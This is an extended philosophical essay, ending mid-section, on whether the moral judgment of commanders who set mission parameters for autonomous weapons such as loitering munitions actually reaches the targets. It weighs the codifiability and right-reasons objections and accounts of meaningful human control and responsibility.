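# Whether human judgment can be transmitted through an autonomous weapon to its targets

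## The objection that machines cannot judge, and the reply that humans already have

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces already have such weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives examples including mines, guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and certain loitering munitions, which are flying bombs that circle over an area until their sensors detect a target.

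Critics of autonomous weapons often say that a machine cannot make a moral judgment, and that nothing incapable of moral judgment should decide who dies in war. Defenders reply that the machine does not need to judge because people already have. In their view, a commander has decided what the weapon may attack, where and for how long, and the weapon carries that decision to the target. How far the reply holds depends on what people actually decide before launch, and on how much of their decision still applies at the time of the strike.

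### How people set up an autonomous weapon

The United States defines these weapons in almost the same words, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Under both definitions, the weapon itself must select and attack the target, so a missile that steers itself towards a target someone has already picked does not count.

Richard Moyes's *Target profiles* (2020), a discussion paper from Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, distinguishes two ways of applying force. An artillery crew applies force to a "where and when" because somebody has concluded that the enemy is at that place now. An autonomous weapon applies force to a "what". It strikes whenever and wherever its sensor readings match a stored pattern, called the target profile. Engineers may write the profile by hand or have software learn it from data. It can be as crude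 as a weight threshold. A common anti-personnel mine explodes under more than about 10 kg, and an anti-vehicle mine under more than about 150 kg. The designer of the smaller mine meant it for soldiers, but its spring responds only to weight, so a ten-year-old child can also set it off.

Mission parameters are the limits and instructions that people set before launch: kinds of target, area, duration, permitted force and conditions for holding fire. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus uses the same phrase in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry* (2022) and points out that even a weapon with no operator needs a human to program its mission first. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a timeframe and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions" or, if they cannot, to break off or get further input from the operator.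 The original directive limited only the time, according to the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2023).

Several people share this work. Designers produce the target profile, choose the sensors and decide which settings a user can change. A commander picks the weapon for the mission and sets the area, hours and force. An operator enters the settings, activates the weapon and sometimes monitors it. The extract from the US directive in the ICRC's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons* places a duty of care on everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon, so the policy allows for judgment to be shared among them.

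Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition at 09:00 to destroy mobile air-defence radars within a 20 km by 20 km area over the next six hours. Israel's Harpy, a real weapon of roughly this sort, searches for a certain type of radar signal and dives at the source. Horowitz (2016) observes in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that it will do so whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school. The commander in our example knows a good deal at launch, but their knowledge is incomplete on each point.

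| At 09:00 the commander knows | The commander does not know |
|---|---|
| The target will be something that emits like a radar of the chosen type | Which radar it will be, or whether the box contains one |
| The edges of the box | The point inside it where the warhead will go off |
| Any strike will come before 15:00 | The minute |
| The size of the warhead | Who will be within its reach |
| What reconnaissance showed that morning | What has moved since |
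| Why the radars matter to the operation | Whether destroying this one will still matter |

The gap in location alone is large. If the warhead endangers people within 50 metres, the box covers about 51,000 times the area endangered by any one strike. More generally, the ICRC says that users of autonomous weapons do not choose, and will probably not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

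In other ways, the example favors the defenders. Militaries already attack radars with autonomous weapons, and a military radar is a lawful target by its nature, whereas a truck or a farmhouse becomes one only through its use. But radars have crews, so the commander who targets one will probably kill people, and the moral objections to autonomous killing still apply.

### Two objections from moral philosophy

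*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, presents the best-known version of the critics' case. They wanted objections that better engineering could not remove, unlike complaints about poor target recognition, which no longer apply once recognition improves. They also hoped to find an objection to autonomous weapons that did not apply equally to driverless cars.

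Purves and his co-authors object that moral judgment is not codifiable, meaning that no one can write it down in full as rules that need no further judgment to apply. As John Danaher sets out the argument in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a machine could exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment were codifiable, and it is not, so a machine cannot exercise it. Purves and his co-authors mostly defend the second premise, which other philosophers also support. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle the code, applying it mechanically will strike us as wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and doubts that moral judgment rests on general principles at all. Even philosophers who favor rules, such as Mill and the modern rule-consequentialists, say that it takes judgment to see when a rule applies.

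Danaher's doubts are mostly about the first step. Programmers need not write out moral principles if a machine can infer its own from a large set of examples, or if engineers can one day copy a human brain in silicon. He is wary of claims about what machines can never do, and after another decade of machine learning that caution looks wise. Still, a machine that learns to reproduce people's moral verdicts may not be judging. The objection leaves open what judging takes, which might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to bring principles and intuitions into balance. Its premise is that a programmed machine would lack all of these.

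The right-reasons objection holds that killing in war must be done for the right reasons, and that a machine acts for no reasons. Just war theory, the main Western tradition of thought about when and how to fight, has long required those who start a war to have a right intention. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser extend this requirement to soldiers in the field. On most philosophical accounts, acting for a reason requires having beliefs and desires, or at least taking some fact to count in favour of the act. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think software does neither.

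Their main illustration is a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself against invasion. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes the example at length. The man takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he doesn't see harm to someone as a reason against anything. He spares civilians, keeps his force proportionate and follows orders, and he is good at killing because none of it troubles him. They argue that if it seems wrong to send this man to war, it should also seem wrong to send a machine, which is no more able to act for moral reasons than he is.

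Many people have resisted that conclusion, and two of the three original authors later conceded a difficulty. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, accepts that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour the machines. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* (2022) argues this way, favouring weapons that cannot have bad reasons over ordinary troops who will probably, but not certainly, have good ones. Dombrovszki adds that driverless cars may also face choices between lives, so the objection may not apply only to weapons. Simpson's *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024) rejects the argument as unsound.

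These critics mostly ask whether the missing reasons matter, while the defenders reply that the reasons are not missing.

### Three kinds of mistake, and a concession

Purves and his colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake that a soldier or a weapon can make. An empirical mistake is getting a relevant fact wrong, such as taking a weather radar for an air-defence radar. A practical mistake is carrying out a sound decision badly, for instance by firing too late. A moral mistake is a failure in the moral judgment that guides the act. They allow that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people do, but they expect moral mistakes to remain. In their view, a machine makes a moral mistake even when it does what morality requires, if it does not do so for moral reasons.

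Danaher illustrates this with invented numbers. A soldier with sound moral judgment is slow and misreads the field, and picks a wrong target 20% of the time, while a machine with no moral judgment does so 5% of the time. Over a hundred attacks, the soldier picks twenty wrong targets and the machine picks five. It is hard to justify the fifteen additional mistakes to the people or households targeted by saying that the soldier had better reasons.

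The objection is pro tanto, meaning that it gives a real reason against using autonomous weapons, but one that other reasons can outweigh. If the weapons were significantly better than human soldiers, for example because they made fewer mistakes, using them could be right all things considered, though the objection would still count against it.

Leveringhaus says the core of the main ethical argument for autonomous weapons is that they would kill fewer civilians. Whether they would is an empirical question, and it is separate from whether they transmit human judgment. A weapon could spare many civilians without transmitting anyone's judgment to its targets, or attack a wedding party while faithfully transmitting a callous commander's judgment.

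### The reply: the judging is already done

Philosophers including Susanne Burri and Michael Robillard have defended versions of this reply. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) states it most plainly. Weapons like the Harpy work within narrow limits and cannot choose principles or goals: "They inherit their goals from us." On this view, it is wrong to compare such a weapon to the sociopathic soldier, who ought to have moral reasons and has none. The weapon is more like a rifle, where the reasons that count belong to whoever fires it.

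A recent military version appears in The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an essay in a magazine of the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank. US forces already control fire through three weapons control statuses:

- Weapons hold: fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- Weapons tight: fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
- Weapons free: fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

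A commander sets the weapons control status to suit the mission, the threat and the surroundings. Soldiers then do not ask permission for every shot, because the commander made the controlling judgment when setting the status. The essay proposes the same arrangement for autonomous weapons. In a declared war zone in the Taiwan Strait, with few civilian ships nearby, a commander might set them to tight or free. In central Tehran they should be on hold, with a human authorising each attack.

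This is a serious proposal, and it fits how armies already work. The radar-hunting munition operates under something like weapons tight, with a match to the target profile standing in for positive identification. But that substitution weakens the comparison with human crews. Weapons tight sets out what a crew must establish before firing, and then a person looks at the screen and decides. Under weapons free, a crew may still decline to shoot at something that looks wrong. The status is a permission, and human crews do some of the judging after the commander has given it. Without a crew, that part of the judging must either have been in the commander's order from the start or be lost. The answer for Tehran is also not really a case of the reply, because if a human authorises each attack, that human judges on the spot and the weapon doesn't have to carry the judgment.

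The ICRC, which wants new treaty limits on these weapons, agrees with part of the reply. In its position paper, it says that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, even if people speak of machines "deciding". It concludes that whoever activates the weapon must assess in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and period, and allow for changes they could reasonably foresee. For the radar hunt, that means assessing, before 09:00, every possible strike across 400 square kilometres and six hours. The ICRC (2026) also holds that people cannot hand these determinations of lawfulness over to machine processes. These are claims about what the law requires of commanders, and they leave open whether commanders can meet those requirements.

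This objection can easily turn into an argument about blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that waging war is permissible only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths, and that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine can be when the weapon is autonomous. Leveringhaus replies that people who deploy a weapon they know may behave unexpectedly have chosen to impose that risk, and that it would be odd to excuse them. Even *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, written by an opponent of autonomous weapons for ICRAC, a group that campaigns for robot arms control, suggests that a commander who knows a weapon's limits could accept responsibility for using it.

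If they are right, a commander who launches the radar hunter without looking at the map is to blame for what follows, precisely because the commander did not judge. So a commander can be responsible for a strike without having judged its targets. The American Mind essay praises a weapons control status as "a decision with a name and an owner". That may well settle whom to court-martial, but it doesn't show that the decision included a judgment about the people the weapon kills.

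### The four premises

Defenders reply, in effect, that the moral judgment of the humans who set the parameters reaches the target through the weapon. This can be called the transmission claim, and it rests on four premises.

1. A human judges morally when setting the parameters.
2. The parameters express that judgment.
3. The weapon adds no choice of its own.
4. The judgment still fits the person and circumstances met at the strike.

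The claim needs all four, and the radar hunt shows how each could fail on its own. The commander might have copied the box from yesterday's order without thinking, so there was no judgment to send. Or the commander might have thought hard and decided that a radar beside the hospital was not worth the risk, but the munition has no setting for hospitals. Two radars might transmit at once, and the software might pick between them by a rule that nobody in the chain of command knows about. Or everything might go as planned until 14:40, when the munition finds a radar still transmitting and its crew walking away with their hands up.

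The codifiability objection originally concerned machines that would have to judge for themselves, but it also applies to the claim that a weapon transmits its commander's judgment. Mission parameters are rules too, and the weapon applies them without further judgment. If nobody can write moral judgment down in full, a commander cannot fully express theirs through a geographic area, a time limit and a target profile, and the weapon can transmit only the part that those parameters capture.

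## What a commander's parameters could carry: verdicts, intentions, reasons or judgment

The word "judgment" can mean a conclusion or the work of reaching one. A court clerk can mail a judge's written judgment to another city, but not the judge's weighing of the evidence. The claim that human judgment can be transmitted through a weapon is much easier to believe in the first sense than in the second.

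Defenders do not always mean either. The essay on the Blog of the APA describes weapons as inheriting human goals, which sounds more like an intention. Critics worry about reasons, and some of them about respect. One of these can be present without the others, as the radar hunt shows once the commander has a purpose. Suppose the commander wants the radars destroyed because they guide missiles that could shoot down helicopters due to evacuate wounded soldiers at 16:00.

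### What could arrive with the munition

A verdict is the easiest of these to carry. By 09:00 the commander has concluded that the munition may destroy radars of a certain type, inside the box and before 15:00, with a warhead of a certain size. Almost all of that fits into the settings, but the commander's permission becomes a requirement. The munition attacks whenever it finds a match, whereas a pilot given the same permission could still leave a particular radar alone.

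The munition can also fulfil an intention. The commander intends to destroy radars of this type, and at 11:20 the munition destroys one. But the commander had only a general intention to kill whoever fits a description, and had no intention about that radar or its crew, having never heard of them.

The commander's reason, the danger to the helicopters, is harder to find in the parameters. A second commander could enter exactly the same settings out of hatred for the people who crew the radars. The two munitions would behave identically in every situation, and no engineer could tell by examining them which commander had which reason. So if the first commander's reason reaches the target, it does so because the strike counts as something the commander did for that reason, not because the settings carry it. People already talk this way about simple devices. A gardener who sets a sprinkler timer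 to save the tomatoes waters them at dawn for that reason, even while asleep. It is a further question whether a munition that searches for hours is similar enough for the same to be true of it.

Parameters carry a commander's attitudes even less well. Suppose the commander respects the enemy crews and regrets having to kill them. No setting records this, and the crews would notice no difference if the commander despised them. Robert Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity, but he concedes in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the strongest form of his argument depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer. If the weapon is only the means by which commanders kill, his objection rests on an account of respect that is "essentially conventional". On such an account, a way of killing can insult its victims whatever the killer feels, much as a gesture can. Thomas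 Nagel sets a still stricter requirement, that hostility must respond to the particular person.

Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, argues that a targeting decision is not morally flawed just because a machine made it. But she concedes, in a passage quoted in Arandjelović's *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, that where the risk to soldiers on the just side is very small, the morally best killing is one in which a soldier "feels the weight of the decision" and kills with empathy and for the right reasons. Her defence of autonomous weapons therefore does not depend on their carrying any such feeling.

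That leaves the activity of judging. Someone who judges a strike notices what is there, works out which features matter, weighs them and stays ready to stop. The commander did some of this before 09:00, about a plan. If the radar that the munition finds at 11:20 is on the roof of a school, the munition still dives, because the settings specify only a type of radar, a box and a time limit, and the commander's verdict covers any radar that fits them. But nobody has judged whether destroying this one is worth the danger to the children, because the commander did not think of schools.

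The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell argues that a person should decide just before the weapon takes effect, because that is the last moment to reconsider. MacIntosh, a philosopher who defends some fire-and-forget weapons, treats this as an objection that defenders must answer. Because the objection concerns the act of judging, they cannot answer it by pointing out that the weapon carries the commander's verdict.

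### What each objection asks for

Purves and his co-authors connect the right-reasons objection to an account by the philosopher Julia Markovits, on which a morally worthy act is one that somebody performs for the reasons that make it right. The objection therefore requires somebody to act for the right reasons, but it does not require anyone to weigh them at the moment of firing.

If destroying a radar on a military base is right, it is because the radar threatens the helicopters and its crew are enemy combatants, and the commander ordered the hunt for those reasons. As long as the strike counts as the commander's act, somebody has killed for the right reasons and the defenders have an answer. The same reasons apply to a radar on the school roof, but they no longer settle whether the strike is right. If it is wrong, it is wrong because of the children, whom nobody considered. If the school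 happens to be empty that day, the strike may be permissible, but the commander was lucky, because nobody considered whether the school would be empty.

Meeting the codifiability objection takes more than this, because somebody has to be able to see when a rule is giving the wrong answer. A commander 100 km away cannot do this just by having a good reason. It would take the activity of judging, or a substitute that gave the same answers. A defender can therefore answer the right-reasons objection in the easy cases and still have no answer to the codifiability objection.

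James Simpson thinks that the right-reasons objection needs no such answer. His four-page reply in the journal *Res Publica* addresses the in-principle version of the argument, which holds that using these weapons would be impermissible even if their moral decisions were just as good as a human's. Simpson says there is very good reason to think this argument unsound. But impermissibility is a stronger conclusion than the pro tanto objection that Purves and his co-authors settle for, so refuting the in-principle version may not refute theirs. If Simpson's reply defeats both, the transmission claim has one fewer objection to answer, and codifiability becomes the one that matters.

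In *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill*, Garry Young prefers weapons without reasons to ordinary soldiers who might have bad ones. Only ideal soldiers would be preferable on the strength of their reasons alone, and Young adds that even this preference is open to the argument that autonomous weapons preserve human life. The transmission claim seems to be a problem for this position, because a weapon that expresses its commander's reasons can express bad ones. The commander who hates the radar crews would be acting through it, and someone who favours sending troops might raise this as an objection.

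Young considers the possibility that the weapon's behaviour is "a direct expression" of its commanders' reasons for deploying it, and rejects this as a ground for favouring troops, whether ordinary or ideal. This rejection is not evidence for or against the transmission claim, because one can accept it whether or not one believes that weapons express their commanders' reasons. Independently of Young's argument, it is hard to see how expression alone could favour troops, since a hateful commander can send infantry as easily as munitions. The infantry might refuse, but that depends on their judgment, not on whose reasons they express.

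### Judging a rule and judging a strike

The first premise of the transmission claim is that a human makes a moral judgment when setting the parameters. A careful commander clearly does some moral thinking before launch, but it is less clear what that thinking is about. A pilot above the school decides whether to fire at a particular roof, while the commander decides how a machine will behave at every roof it might encounter.

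In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu argue that how a human ought to act and how people ought to program a machine to act are different moral questions. They reject the Reduction to Acts Thesis, which says that people ought to program an autonomous system to do whatever a human ought to do in the same circumstances. They think it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do something that would be wrong for a human to do. One of their arguments is that people can know in advance how the machine will behave, and this knowledge can change what they do.

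Suppose the enemy learns that the munition will strike any matching radar that transmits, even on a school. Radar crews then have less reason to shelter on school roofs, and the rule might endanger fewer children overall than a pilot known to spare schools. The law of war would still forbid an attack whose expected harm to civilians was excessive. But a commander who thought this through would have made a real moral judgment about the rule and its effects across many cases. If the munition later hit a school, the strike would follow from that judgment, even though nobody had judged that this particular school was worth hitting.

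The first premise can therefore be true without establishing the defenders' claim that the commander has already judged the strike, because the commander has judged only a rule that allows it.

### A sufficient condition in place of a moral code

The codifiability objection casts doubt on the second premise, that the parameters express the commander's judgment. Burri replies, in effect, that expressing part of that judgment may be enough.

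Arandjelović quotes a passage in which Burri says that autonomous weapons can "almost exclusively inflict only permissible harm" without being sophisticated moral thinkers, as long as a conscientious commander deploys them only in contexts where they can identify sufficient conditions for permissible killing. The weapons do not have to replace soldiers in every situation or plan missions.

A sufficient condition guarantees a result without being the only way to get it, as being a mother is sufficient for being a parent. This matters because the philosophers who deny codifiability deny that anyone can write a complete moral code. Such a code would contain a test F such that, for every possible strike,

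*the strike is permissible if and only if F holds.*

Burri's commander needs something much weaker: a context K and a test S such that, for every strike in K,

*if S holds, the strike is permissible.*

The weaker test can exclude any number of permissible strikes. When S does not hold, the weapon does not fire, and the result is a missed target. Recognising a suitable context is hard to codify, but no one has to codify it, because the commander makes that judgment using maps, reconnaissance and the time of day.

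This works in some contexts. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles can use a test as crude as "small, very fast and heading for us". On open water, with no civilian aircraft nearby, it is hard to think of anything that passes this test but should be spared.

The radar hunt is harder. Here S is "it emits the signal of an enemy air-defence radar". In wartime that is normally enough to make an attack permissible, but not if the radar is on a school, friendly troops have just captured it, or the crew is trying to surrender. The commander can add an exception for each of these only if the munition can detect it, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end.

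For the test to be "enough" rather than "normally enough", it would need a last clause, *and nothing else here matters*. No sensor can detect that, so the commander has to vouch for the context by predicting that the box will contain nothing morally important that the munition cannot detect. Burri's argument does avoid the codifiability objection, but it relies on this prediction. The prediction is fairly safe for the half-minute in which a missile approaches a ship, but it is a very large claim to make about 400 square kilometres of inhabited country over six hours.

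Burri can answer that the forecast need not be perfect, since "almost exclusively" allows exceptions. Suppose that 98% of the strikes that pass the test are permissible. Over fifty strikes, a commander should expect one that is not, and if the strikes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 64%. Soldiers might well do worse, and then it could be right to send the munitions. But their error rate would only help justify deploying them, and in the exceptional case the commander's judgment plainly did not reach the target.

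Arandjelović accepts that Burri's argument succeeds but thinks it concedes too much. He thinks moral judgment looks impossible to codify only because people are inconsistent with themselves and one another, and that critics demand more of machines than of humans. He also objects to contrasting interpretation of a principle with mechanical procedure, since the brain that interprets also obeys the laws of physics. That may be a good reply to someone who says no machine could ever judge, but it doesn't help the commander. Even if the commander's brain is a mechanism, no one can enter its workings into a munition that accepts a box, a time limit and a signal type. And if the commander would decide the school case differently from one day to the next, there is no settled judgment for the parameters to express.

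Another response is to have a person watch and supply the missing clause as events unfold. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, would prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop but would accept, under restrictive conditions, some "on-the-loop" weapons, which a person supervises and can stop. A supervisor who sees the school and calls off the attack has done some of the judging at the target, so the parameters don't have to carry all of it.

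### Whether the weapon follows the commander's reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions, tracking and tracing, for how closely a weapon's behaviour must follow what its commander cares about. They want to explain "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners and diplomats use for the control people must keep over weapons, often without defining it.

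Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people control what they do when the process that produces their action responds to reasons and is their own. A man with agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help and agree that he ought to go out, but still stay indoors. His behaviour does not respond to a reason he accepts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the process by which the commander acts, and ask whether that whole process responds to reasons.

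The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and therefore to the facts that bear on them. The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. A system can give a run of right answers without meeting the tracking condition. One of the paper's examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

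To apply this to the radar hunt, one varies the facts and checks whether the munition's behaviour changes when the commander's reasons do.

| Suppose that | Does the commander still have good reason to strike? | Does the munition strike? |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy radar is transmitting from a military base | Yes | Yes |
| The box contains no radar | No | No |
| A cheap decoy is imitating the radar's signal | No | Yes |
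| The radar is on the roof of a school in session | Probably not | Yes |
| The radar is silent, waiting for the helicopters | Yes | No |

The munition is wasted on the decoy and the classifier fails on the husky because each responds to something that usually accompanies what it is meant to find. The munition also strikes the school and flies past the silent radar, so it both attacks things the commander had reason to spare and misses things the commander had reason to attack.

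A callous commander would have less reason to object, because a munition that cannot detect schools perfectly suits someone who does not care about them and so has no reason to spare the one in the table. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of result. They describe a commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon he knows cannot comply with the laws of war. In their view, the weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. They regard meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for a weapon to be acceptable.

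This is awkward for anyone who uses the transmission claim to defend autonomous weapons morally. The fewer things a commander cares about, the more faithfully a crude weapon carries that commander's judgment, so the weapon loses the judgment of a conscientious commander, who cares about many things.

There are two ways to reduce the loss. First, other people can supply the reasons, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also count those of designers, programmers and legislators. If engineers made the munition ignore signals near any school on a stored list, it would respond to a reason that the commander had forgotten. Second, people can change the surroundings instead of the machine. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if planners give the car a separate lane. Drawing the box over empty desert does the same for the munition, which still cannot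 respond to schools but will not encounter any. Burri's restriction to suitable contexts works this way.

How well an autonomous weapon can track the relevant reasons depends on the battlefield. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the robots of the time could not do this in unstructured surroundings, and that letting them start attacks there without supervision would put them outside meaningful human control. They left open the possibility that later weapons might track these reasons better if militaries limited them to suitable operations.

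### Whether anyone understood enough to judge

Under the tracing condition, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one human among those who design, program, operate or deploy a weapon to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that people may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Similarly, people trace a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash back to the decision to drink, even though the driver may have been in no state to control the car at the time.

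The same person has to understand both the weapon's limits and the circumstances of its use. The engineers behind the radar hunter might know that it cannot tell a school from a barracks, and assume that commanders will keep it away from schools. The commander might accept responsibility for the mission, and assume that such an advanced munition checks its surroundings. Although they have all thought about schools, nobody has judged that the risk of hitting one is acceptable. The first premise can fail in this way without anyone being lazy or callous.

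Would proper procedure prevent it? Another scholar, Roorda, has argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting process will use autonomous weapons only where these behave as intended, so no one needs to approve each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require someone close to the strike in space or time, but they doubt that procedure is enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before each deployment:

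- how the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power compare with those of human-operated weapons, and whether civilians may be in the area
- whether it can comply with the law in that particular place
- how much supervision the mission may need
- whether staff could deactivate it at once
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software
- how well trained its operators are

An order to consider all this does not make a commander able to do it.

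Even when somebody understands the weapon, the tracing condition does not require a judgment about the target. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the method is random and cannot blame the coin. The decision traces back easily to that person, even though they never judged that the option the coin selected was better.

### What the commander controls

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich proposed an account of control in 2019 that fits the coin toss well. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order the commander can give such that:

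1. if the commander gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
2. if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

On this account, the weapon need not respond to moral reasons, which makes the requirement on the weapon weaker than the tracking condition. But the outcome has to follow the order, and merely making an outcome more likely does not count as controlling it.

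Suppose the box contains four matching radars and the munition will attack at most one. Given its search pattern and the crews' habits, it has a 35% chance of attacking the radar at an airfield, 25% the one on a hill, 20% the one by a bridge and 10% the one on the school, with a 10% chance of finding nothing. Without the order, the chance of any strike is zero. The order therefore creates the danger to the school, but in nine similar situations out of ten the munition does not attack it, so the first condition fails and the commander does not control whether the munition hits the school. By the same reasoning, the commander does not control whether it hits the airfield. The commander does control what Himmelreich calls a probabilistic outcome, which here is that the munition goes out and hits one of the four radars or none.

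Himmelreich uses this distinction against the argument that nobody is responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Three plausible claims are inconsistent: that the commander does not control the particular strike, that responsibility requires control, and that the commander is responsible for the particular strike. Himmelreich gives up the third and holds the commander responsible for taking the risk. A killer who uses a machine to kill one of two captives at random does not control which one dies, but is obviously still responsible. Responsibility does not depend on bad intentions either. A rescue commander who sends rangers after an injured climber must answer for the decision if the climber and a ranger die, even if nobody should blame the commander for it.

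This is a persuasive account of who has to answer for a strike, but it supports the transmission claim much less. Whatever the munition does after launch, it will hit one of the four or none, so the commander controls that outcome only by deciding whether to launch. A commander who knew the odds may have judged that the launch was worth a one-in-ten risk of hitting the school. But that judgment covers the airfield and the school alike, so it cannot explain why the munition attacks one and not the other. That depends on which crew is transmitting when the munition flies past and on how its software ranks the signals it receives.

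## Whether the weapon is a tool, an agent or something in between

The third premise of the transmission claim is that the weapon adds no choice of its own. When four radars transmit inside the box and the munition dives at the one by the bridge, something has determined which radar it attacks. The premise looks false if choosing just means determining which of several permitted targets to hit, but true if only a being with reasons can choose, because the munition has none.

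Existing weapons already settle which target to strike. In the Jacobin interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Robert Sparrow describes an American anti-ship missile that crews fire in the general direction of an enemy fleet. The missile recognises the ships and heads for the most valuable one. The missiles fly in waves, so once one has destroyed its target, the next goes for the second-ranked ship. Nobody at the launcher picks that second ship, but a defender will say that whoever wrote the ranking made the choice when they wrote it.

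### Robillard's dilemma

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, gives this defender an argument. He is replying both to Sparrow's claim that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible and to Purves and his co-authors. In his view, both rely on an incoherent picture, in which a weapon makes genuine decisions and yet is not responsible for them. The argument goes like this:

1. Either an autonomous weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense or it isn't. Such an agent can guide itself by moral reasons and by evidence, and can bear responsibility as well as rights or interests.
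2. If the weapon is an agent, it is responsible for what it does. People might then wrong it by switching it off, reprogramming it or making it fight their wars.
3. If the weapon is not an agent, its "decisions" are those of the people who programmed and deployed it. They are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to, and could have acted otherwise.
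4. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, morally no different from an unforeseeable fault in any other piece of equipment.

The radar-hunting munition is not an agent in this sense. When it hits the radar by the bridge, the engineers have set the ranking and the commander has chosen to launch, and no third party shares the decision. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard wants designers and commanders to accept that there are "no killer robots, just us". He worries that if they think of the machine's actions as cut off from their own, they have an excuse not to ask what they did wrong.

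The first step is hard to dispute, since everything either is an agent of this kind or isn't. The problem is the third step, which infers "people decided" from "the weapon did not decide". In Himmelreich's example, a killer uses a machine to kill one of two captives at random. The killer is responsible for the death, but nobody chose which captive would die.

Robillard's dilemma works much better for responsibility than for choice. Either somebody is responsible for a harm or it was an accident, but an outcome can be settled without anybody having chosen it. Robillard comes close to saying this himself when he allows that what a weapon does may not match the intentions of anyone who contributed to it. He attributes this to the blind spots in every large collective effort, not to the machine's autonomy. The concession doesn't weaken his case about responsibility, but it seriously weakens the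 claim that the contributors' judgment reached the target.

He also says that a weapon with some autonomy would be responsible in direct proportion to it. This is hard to reconcile with a strict choice between tool and agent. If autonomy comes in degrees, a weapon might be slightly responsible and its deployers responsible for the rest, which is at least close to the in-between status he calls incoherent.

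### Treating a weapon like an office

Robillard compares weapons that are not agents to institutions. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a set of decision procedures is carried out by software or by an office full of workers. When a benefits office turns down a claim under its rules, the refusal may not be any one clerk's decision, but people wrote the rules and keep applying them. If the refusal was unjust, one looks at how the office works and who should have noticed the injustice. Robillard thinks we should look at a bad strike in the same way.

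The comparison explains how a decision can be human even if no one person made it, which suits a weapon that several people have set up. But institutions can also reach decisions that none of their members believe in. Suppose three officers must decide whether to add an old type of radar to the munition's list of permitted targets. They vote on three questions and add the type if a majority says yes to each.

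| | Do only armed forces use it? | Can the munition recognise it reliably? | Is destroying it worth the danger to bystanders? | Own view: list it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second officer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third officer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every question passes by two votes to one, so the radar goes on the list, although all three officers think it should stay off. Philosophers call such a result a discursive dilemma. If the munition later destroys such a radar, Robillard can rightly hold the officers to account for using a bad procedure. But the strike does not carry any officer's judgment that such radars are fair targets, since each of them judged the opposite. The weapon added no choice of its own, so the third premise is true, but the transmission claim still fails. Software that learns from examples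 may also settle cases in ways that nobody chose.

Robillard's comparison may also make the software look better than it is. A clerk who sees that a rule is about to cut off a dying man's income can put the file aside and find a supervisor. If it makes no moral difference whether workers or software carry out a procedure, that must be because the workers apply it as blindly as a program would, and most people would consider this a fault in an office.

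### Killer robots or robots for killing

Sparrow reaches part of Robillard's conclusion from the opposite side. In *Robots and respect*, he starts from Nagel's idea that people must relate to their enemies as persons, even in war. This relationship seems to be missing when a robot selects the target, because no one appears to decide whether the target should live or die.

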